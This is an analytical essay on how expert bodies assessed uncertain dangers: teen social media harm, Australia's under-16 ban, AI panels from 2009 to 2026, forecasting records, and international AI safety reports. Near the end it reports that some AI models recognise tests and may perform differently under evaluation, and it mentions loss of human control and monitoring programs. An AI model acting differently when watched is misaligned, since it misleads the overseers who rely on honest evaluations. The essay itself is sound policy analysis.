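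Murthy's rule is hard to apply because the advisory did not describe any result that would show social media to be sufficiently safe. A toy either passes its test or fails, but a social media company could run studies for years without knowing whether it had met the standard. The committee's approach has the opposite weakness, because a company can make harm harder to show by withholding data.

The bodies also gave different weight to averages. Suppose social media lowers the wellbeing of one teenager in ten by 9 points on a 100-point scale and raises everyone else's by 1 point. The average change is zero, even though a tenth of teenagers are much worse off.

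The committee wrote that if the overall experience ranged from harmful to neutral, restrictions would be justified to protect the most vulnerable. It hesitated because some vulnerable teenagers also benefit, including gay and transgender teenagers who find support online that they lack at home. A ban might therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to help. Murthy listed similar benefits but gave more weight to the harms.

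The two bodies also had different assignments, which widened the gap between their conclusions. The office defines an advisory as dealing with a problem that needs the nation's immediate attention, so publishing one means raising an alarm. Six philanthropic organisations had asked the National Academies to judge the "relative risks and benefits" of online media. The statement of task that the academies published covered social media's effects on 13-to-18-year-olds in general, which favours an answer about averages. But it also covered whether effects differed between groups, so the committee could have given harm to some adolescents as much prominence as the lack of a proven effect on adolescents overall.

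Murthy and the committee both wanted better design standards, more data for researchers, digital literacy lessons and stronger action against online harassment. The main difference was that Murthy asked governments to strengthen and enforce minimum ages, while the committee recommended no specific limits on access. In the academies' press release, *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health*, Lowry (2023) described the committee's approach as "judicious".

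Murthy had raised an alarm while admitting uncertainty. The National Academies' committee stated its uncertainty and avoided reassurance, and the academies' four-page summary, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), said that "this does not mean that no action is needed". But neither Murthy nor the committee estimated the probability that social media seriously harmed, say, one teenager in twenty. Such a figure would have helped parents decide whether to keep phones out of bedrooms at night, and legislators decide whether to set an age limit.

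### Small correlations in large surveys

In the most common type of study, researchers ask many teenagers how much they use social media and how they feel. Researchers can choose among many measures of both, and their choices can change the result. To address this, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis in 2019 on surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and regularly eating potatoes was almost as strongly associated with lower wellbeing.

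An association that explains only 0.4% of the variation can still correspond to a sizeable difference in risk. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users and 10% of all teenagers are depressed. With an association of that size, the depression rate could be 8.1% among light users and 11.9% among heavy users, which is nearly 50% higher. If heavy use caused that difference, it would matter a great deal to public health.

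Orben and Przybylski had also combined several kinds of screen use. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that this diluted stronger associations between social media and poor mental health, especially among girls. Haidt, a social psychologist, later argued against early use in *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller that recommends keeping smartphones from children until age 14. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* credits the book with a huge contribution to public concern.

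Haidt's side is right that an average over all screen use can hide harm from one kind, but the sceptics are also right that none of these surveys can show what causes what. The National Academies give the example of a teenager who learns that their parents are divorcing and turns to social media for comfort. If the teenager becomes depressed months later, even researchers who tracked them over time might wrongly attribute the depression to social media.

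The committee listed poverty, gun violence, isolation and climate change among the other proposed explanations for young people's worsening mental health. It also noted that teenage suicide rates had been unusually low in the 1990s and 2000s, so part of the later rise might be a return to an earlier level. The National Academies later had to replace the graph supporting this argument so that its recent figures all covered ages 15 to 19.

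### When Facebook reached the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin realised that this made a natural experiment, and published their results in 2022. They compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived at a college, and used colleges that were still waiting for it to allow for other changes over the same period:

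effect = change at colleges that had just got Facebook − change at colleges still waiting

According to the U.S. Surgeon General, a study using 359,827 survey observations found that Facebook's arrival increased depression by 9% and anxiety by 12% relative to their earlier levels. If 20 students in 100 had been depressed before, about 22 would be depressed afterwards. One of the economists behind the study suggested that this could mean more than 300,000 new cases of depression across all US colleges.

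This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple survey, because students did not choose when Facebook would reach their college. It also reflects the effects of a whole community adopting a platform, including any effects on people who stay off it. It would be misleading if mental health was already changing differently at the colleges that got Facebook first.

The study's relevance to today's teenagers is less certain. Its subjects were college students using an early website, mostly before smartphones and endless feeds of recommended videos. Murthy argued that younger people might be harmed more because their brains are still developing. This is plausible, but a study of college students can't test it. The committee urged researchers to look for more natural experiments like the roll-out.

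### Asking people to stop

Researchers can also ask some people to use social media less and compare them with others who carry on as usual. In one small randomised trial that Murthy cited, college-aged participants who limited themselves to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less depressed. Depression scores improved by more than 35% among those who were most depressed at the start. In another trial, young people and adults deactivated a platform for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved about 25% to 40% as much as it typically does with psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

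Random assignment removes the problem of depressed people choosing to spend more time online. But participants know whether they have given up an app, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. These trials were also short and did not focus on adolescents.

Trials in which individuals quit may also underestimate the benefits of a shared restriction. A student who quits alone could miss a party that friends arrange on the app, but if the whole class quit, they could arrange it some other way. A restriction on everyone could also harm a teenager whose only supportive community is online. These trials cannot measure either effect.

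Together, the experiments give more reason for concern than the small correlations do. They support Murthy's call for precautions but don't contradict the committee's narrower finding, because the strongest experiments tested people older than the adolescents parents were worried about, often on older versions of the platforms.

### Why the evidence comes late

Almost every American teenager uses social media, so researchers have few non-users to compare them with. The National Academies point out that in a population where everyone smokes, smoking could not explain much about why some people get lung cancer and others don't. The teenagers who stay off social media may differ from users in other ways, such as family income or how strict their parents are.

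Platforms change while researchers study them. The Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023) explains that participants in a long study may have moved to an app that did not exist when the study began. The Facebook study appeared about sixteen years after the college roll-out ended. A similarly slow study of the video apps teenagers used in 2023 would appear in the late 2030s, when those teenagers would be around thirty.

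Companies could answer some questions much sooner by changing a feature for a random group of users and measuring how long those people stay online, but outside researchers rarely get access to such data. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which staff had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The committee noted that outsiders could not verify the methods or results. In the same research, most users found Instagram helpful or neutral in managing mental health problems, so the leak did not establish whether Instagram was harmful on average.

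The committee accepted that companies had some good reasons to keep data private. Their algorithms are trade secrets, and someone could use personal records for blackmail or surveillance. It still wanted them to give researchers access, and asked Congress to step in if they refused. Until researchers have access, companies can cite gaps in the evidence, which exist partly because the companies withhold data.

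Murthy wrote that children "don't have the luxury of waiting years" for a full answer. The evidence dilemma is especially acute here because a child who is 13 when a six-year study starts will be an adult when it ends.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia went ahead with an age limit, and since 10 December 2025 it has required large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. When the rule took effect, companies risked fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents faced no penalty.

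The official results come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the online safety regulator, eSafety. Because eSafety enforces the law, it is partly judging its own work. But it designed the evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and had outside academics review the report. It surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the law took effect and again about three months later.

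| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Of the 803 children in the follow-up, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Even children without accounts could often watch or read public posts. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

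An independent study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. It also compared adolescents just below and just above 16 and found no sudden difference in use at that age. Such a difference would have been evidence that the law was working, because the two groups should be similar apart from whether the law applies to them.

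However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had calculated that 450 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a very large gap in daily use, 45 percentage points. Between the two surveys, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The gap between the groups grew by 18 points, which hints at some effect, but the groups were small and older teenagers may have been changing their habits anyway.

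These results provide a lot of evidence about enforcement but very little about whether social media harms teenagers. As Amrit Kaur Purba put it in a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News, "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and one child in ten lost an account, the average would rise by half a point, which a survey of about 800 children would probably miss.

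In June 2026 Australia announced that it would double the maximum penalty, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). The minister in charge, Anika Wells, later said that tougher penalties had forced companies to lock out more teenagers (Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026)). She has an interest in the law's success, and the survey results published so far predate the change.

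### Other governments and the courts

Other governments have acted without waiting for better results. Barnes and colleagues report that France's National Assembly passed a bill to bar children under 15 from social media accounts, with provisions for parental consent, and that Britain announced a plan for under-16s in June 2026. GMX reports that British ministers want "highly effective" age checks, a stricter standard than Australia's "reasonable steps". Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) lists Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among other countries advancing similar laws.

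American courts have dealt with harm to individuals. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Campaigners also celebrated a New Mexico verdict from the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

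In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The case could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, according to Newsday (2026). But the jurors were deciding whether two companies had harmed one person. Their verdict is equally consistent with Murthy's warning and the committee's view that some adolescents come to harm, and it does not show how common such harm is.

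### Which reading has held up better

Murthy's approach has won more support from governments, but legislators respond to worried parents as well as to research, so that support doesn't show that his reading of the evidence is more accurate. The first three months of Australia's restrictions appear to justify the committee's doubts about whether broad restrictions were practical, though better age checks could still prove the committee wrong.

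Newer research has given Murthy's side some support. The Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*, which followed a group of Australian adolescents, says its findings suggest "there is value" in waiting until children are older before giving them accounts. Because the researchers did not assign the adolescents to groups, they could adjust only for the differences they measured.

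The committee was right that the evidence did not establish harm to adolescents as a whole. But Murthy was probably right that governments should not wait for that proof before requiring safer designs and access to data, since those steps would do little damage if the danger turned out to be small. A strict age limit is harder to judge, because it could protect some teenagers while cutting off support for others.

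Australia may produce better evidence. eSafety plans to publish further results, including on mental health, through 2027 and 2028. If enforcement improves and far fewer children use the platforms, researchers could see what happens when a whole age group cuts back together, which the earlier trials could not test. If most children stay on the platforms, the later surveys will be no better than the first at showing whether social media was harming them.

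## What AI's professional bodies said, 2009 to 2026

The National Academies' committee on social media judged products that other people had built, whereas most of the experts on the professional bodies' artificial intelligence (AI) panels build or study AI systems for a living. They understand the technology better than outsiders, but raising an alarm could reduce their funding and freedom. From 2009 to 2021 these panels mostly played down the most dramatic dangers, and some of their statements have held up much better than others.

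### The "comfort of scientists"

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, when he set up a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They were prominent AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. In February 2009, 19 of them met at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly because the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA was held there.

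The panel's chairs published its findings in August 2009 in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). One subgroup considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical about this and about a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

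AI's slow progress was part of the explanation. Biologists in 1975 had faced a sudden new ability to alter genes, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and many researchers found its pace disappointing. They also had reason to distrust bold forecasts, since Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The panel also thought the fears came mainly from novelists, film-makers and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who wrote about a coming technological "singularity".

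The panel was right that progress had been slow, but slow progress was mainly a reason to expect little in the next few years, and the panel's subject was the long term. A panel can reasonably trust experiments more than films, but the fact that the fears came from films was even weaker evidence against them, because making a film about a danger does not make it less likely.

Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and no dates, so nobody can check how low the "low likelihood" was. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely one was. If the experts had yet to define the event, they can't have known much about its likelihood. They had good grounds to tell the public they were sceptical and unsure, but they proposed saying they were comfortable.

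The panel's research advice was better. It recommended work on verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce surprises, and on getting machines to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Another subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims. The panel knew of no such case but still wanted research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel was therefore willing to prepare for an unproven danger when members could see how existing technology might lead to it.

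About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the outside warnings "too alarmist". By then, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed somebody would give the machine a description of its surroundings. When neural networks could provide that description, all those methods became more useful at once. The networks' core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this success and that many had abandoned neural networks.

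This weakens one of the 2009 panel's main reasons for reassurance, which was that progress had been slow. The field was slow partly because it lacked one ingredient, so its pace was a poor guide to what would happen when that ingredient arrived. Even so, Selman did not think the researchers who had changed their minds agreed on a response. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments in sealed laboratories. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already had ordinary uses. He preferred building safeguards into the systems, including separate programs to monitor them.

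### "Not imminent" and "not possible"

Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for one study and proposed a century-long programme. Stanford University accepted the idea in 2014, according to the resulting programme, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to report on the state of the field.

The first panel had 17 members, five of whom had also served on the 2009 panel. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to in the near future. The report also said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

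Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, objected to the last claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell overstated the claim, which the panel had hedged with "probably". But the panel offered little support for even the hedged version, and researchers had been treating human-level AI as a goal for sixty years.

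Russell also argued that work on a distant danger should not wait, because the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he said, nobody would put off the work until 2068.

A danger that is not imminent may still be likely. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year for ten years and 1% a year for the forty years after that. In the first five years the chance is only about 0.5%, so a panel could truthfully call the threat "not imminent". Over the whole fifty years it is:

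1 − (0.999¹⁰ × 0.99⁴⁰) ≈ 34%

The 2016 panel's finding of no imminent threat was true at the time, on any ordinary meaning of "imminent". But a newspaper reader could easily have taken it to mean that the danger was both far off and unlikely, especially next to a sentence about superhuman robots being impossible.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put a 5% chance on the long-run result being "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is well above any sensible threshold for a warning, and it is compatible with the panel's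 statement that nothing was imminent. If the panel had printed such a figure beside its finding, readers would have been much less likely to mistake the finding for an estimate of long-run risk.

### The five-year gap

The second AI100 panel, which also had 17 members, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. Peter Stone had led the first panel and now chaired the standing committee. He told Stanford HAI, the university institute that runs AI100, that AI100's reports were unusual because "AI insiders" wrote them and each new panel would comment on what had changed.

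The 2021 panel took a darker tone than its predecessor. It concentrated on harms that people could already see, such as disinformation, discrimination and the habit of treating AI as a cure-all. The panel was right to warn the public about these real dangers, which were also the easiest to find evidence for.

Fourteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stanford had set up AI100 to follow AI for a century, but the programme's next report was not due until 2026, so it published no full assessment during the four years in which chatbots spread around the world. A five-year cycle makes it easy to compare one report with the last, and it would have suited the field that the 2009 panel described.

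### Warnings by signature

The best-known warnings of 2023 came from individuals. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another neural network pioneer, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

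Between the two, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI, including Horvitz, published their own letter. They acknowledged concerns about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs, but did not list loss of control. They called for researchers to work together on the concerns they listed.

Scientists can sign a one-sentence statement within days because they don't have to agree on the reasons for it. This also meant that readers of the May statement couldn't tell whether a typical signatory thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%, which evidence had persuaded the signatories, or what might change their minds. Some critics suspected company leaders of advertising the power of their products. That may have been true of some, but Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and many academics who signed had no product to sell.

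The laboratories did not pause, and no catastrophe followed in the next six months. The March letter's signatories had asked for time to develop shared safety rules and had not predicted a disaster by September, so this outcome does not make the letter a false alarm, but it does make the letter hard to judge. A professional society could have supplied what both letters lacked by publishing the range of its members' estimates, as Grace's survey had done, along with the arguments behind the high and low figures.

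For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, an AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general, human-level AI. Readers learned much more from this figure than they would have from a consensus statement, because it showed that about a quarter of respondents did not share the majority's doubts. The forecast will be hard to check because companies keep adding new methods as they scale up the old ones.

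### A conference as an assessment body

In October 2025 a Stanford researcher proposed a more permanent arrangement in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). The paper argued that governments were getting plenty of AI research and some good summaries of it, but that no established process existed for working out what AI scientists agreed on. NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and received over 25,000 paper submissions in 2025.

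Bommasani considered the alternatives and found them unsuitable. An international report on AI safety, written by 96 experts, was meant only to collect evidence and had already taken many months. Government summits on AI depended too much on politics. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, told the British summit that the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani wrote the paper before the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI.

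The proposal borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An open call for nominations would come before governments and organisations picked the experts. Participants would try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they still disagreed, they would describe the disagreement using a fixed set of terms for likelihood. Bommasani suggested that NeurIPS start with small pilots.

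NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and company researchers fill many of its sessions. Bommasani acknowledges both problems and thinks the conference could manage them much as it manages conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. That seems optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to somebody else, but a large share of the experts have a conflict on whether the whole industry should slow down.

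The other difficulty is that AI researchers disagree about the larger dangers, and the evidence changes from month to month. Bommasani replies that a good process would bring uncertainty and debate into the open rather than aim for agreement on everything. On that view, the estimates and dissents would be the most useful things it published. An annual conference could also update them far more often than the climate panel does. A process that waited for consensus would probably have published little about loss of control in 2009, 2016 or 2025.

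### "Out of date by the time you read it"

The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its panel of 12, whose message on danger was very different from the first panel's. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve conclusions, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel called cybersecurity a major area of risk, which bears out the 2009 panel's concern about malware. It also said that few people had predicted AI's current state even five years earlier, and that readers should expect as many surprises in the next five years if the pace continues.

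The panel also warned its readers, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, noted how frank this was. The warning is also a strong argument against waiting until 2031 for the next report.

Evidence that conflicted with one of the panel's conclusions appeared within two weeks. The panel credited AI's main advances since 2021 to scaling, which means training systems with more and more data and computing power. It thought scaling was running short of fresh, high-quality data and becoming too expensive, and it expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

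On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that the company had kept private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, described how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to guess the next fragment of text. The measure, log-perplexity or "loss", falls as the guesses improve. Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models released since 2022. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them:

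| Period | Fall in log-perplexity per year |
|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 |

The second rate is about seven times the first. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself was falling by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Progress should not have sped up like this if the method had reached its limits.

However, the figures do not refute the panel's claim, which was about the supply of data and computing power. Loss measures the result of training, and better algorithms can reduce it without more data. The panel had predicted that algorithms would matter more. Its account also fits the years before 2026 well. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress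 in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

The break in the trend also has several possible explanations. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together in a model released around March 2026. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape came from the way OpenAI had measured loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one draws the lines, and that two broad indexes of model capability show no matching break.

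Anthropic, a rival company, released its own curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Kaplan (2026) presented the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss can therefore barely change while models become much more capable, as happened at OpenAI until early 2026.

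The evidence suggests that pretraining had more room for improvement than the panel's summary implied, but it does not necessarily show that overall progress sped up sevenfold. The panel could not have used the loss figures, because OpenAI published them 12 days after the report. Assessors of AI depend on companies to disclose such data, as do researchers who study social media.

### How the forecasters did

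Most statements by professional bodies are too vague to score, but many individual forecasts are not. Some of the best evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, ran between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. In 2025 the institute reviewed the questions that had come due. On AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

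| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years late, and the experts' was 2030.

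These four errors are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, because the same improvements in language models led to all four results. The participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Their error on AI was still serious for anyone relying on their advice, since the superforecasters had given a one-in-forty chance to something that happened three years later.

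The same superforecasters had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the long-term risks, so the short-term results do not show that the experts' higher figure deserves more trust. A forecaster who misjudges how soon machines will solve hard mathematics problems may still be right about whether people will keep control of the machines.

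Newer forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, some readers accused him of believing company hype. He was also too cautious. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

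Todd graded his own work and chose which forecasts to include, and 18 months covers only one stretch of AI history. His admission that he had been too slow makes the comparison more believable, but it also supports his larger argument that powerful AI is close.

Other people, including some of the best-informed, have made predictions that were too bold. In 2016, the year of the first AI100 report, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists long after 2021, partly because the job involves much more than reading scans. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but the software industry as a whole had not reached that level by then.

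Todd reckons that the heads of AI companies were the main group to err on the optimistic side, and only slightly. Someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. An assessment body might be reluctant to use forecasts from people who raise money by sounding confident, but it could apply a discount like Todd's and publish the result beside the estimates of academics and superforecasters. In 2022, this would have given governments a wide range of dates for the Olympiad result, and the true date would have been much more likely to fall within it.

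## Official scientific assessments of AI, 2024 to 2026

While AI100 was between reports, governments began to support assessments of their own. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they agreed to back what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report on 1 July 2026.

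Both work much faster than the climate panel or a typical National Academies committee. Even so, both warn governments that solid evidence about AI's dangers may arrive too late to be useful.

### Who writes the reports, and what they may not say

The British government started the *International AI Safety Report* and provides much of its staff. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) was the work of 96 experts, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the draft, but the writers decide what to include. AI companies also comment, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026.

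Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition. Of these, only the United States is missing from the 2026 list, although American researchers still helped write the report.

The UN panel took longer to set up. In September 2024, UN experts called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, co-chair it. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sets out its rules, which differ in several ways from those of the older project.

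| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers; the chair leads a separate team of writers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members for three years |
| Control of the text | The writers decide; advisers give technical feedback only | The members decide; the UN does not review or approve the findings |
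| Disagreement | The text describes the range of expert views without naming who holds them | Members declare "broad consensus", and nobody has to endorse every point |
| Limits | No recommendations of specific policies | No prescribing of policy, and nothing on military AI |
| Support | Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN staff, with help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

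Neither project needs governments to approve its summary line by line, as the IPCC does. This saves time and prevents delegates from softening the text, but makes it easier for governments to disown the findings.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not independent. Bengio leads both, several other people have worked on both, and the panel cites the report for some of its main claims. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement in 1941 between Compton's committee and the British report, which the committee had not seen when it judged an atomic bomb feasible.

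The UN panel must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can tell governments that nobody has a reliable way to oversee AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human help. It can describe what a law on reporting accidents might achieve, but it should not tell governments to pass one. The members did not always keep to this rule. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, both of which most readers would call recommendations.

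The ban on military subjects is a more serious limit because it prevents the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly from covering autonomous weapons. The panel does explain the omission, so an attentive reader won't mistake it for reassurance.

The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, and on economics it does this well. It sets out forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages, and explains which assumptions make them differ. It is much vaguer about how far its own members agree. They declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers can't tell whether 39 of the 40 members supported a particular sentence or only 25. A National Academies committee member who disagrees can at least publish a dissent.

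### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI sometimes improves quickly and unexpectedly, so governments have to make decisions before much evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work.

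The UN panel's summary instead says that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, "but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". This version mentions only the danger of waiting, which makes the choice look easier than it is.

Evidence lags behind most new technologies, but the UN panel gives several reasons why AI is especially hard to assess:

- Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.
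- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, so its score may not show how it would handle new questions.
- Models now score almost perfectly on many tests, which therefore cannot tell a very capable model from an even better one.
- Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then perform differently from how they would in ordinary use.

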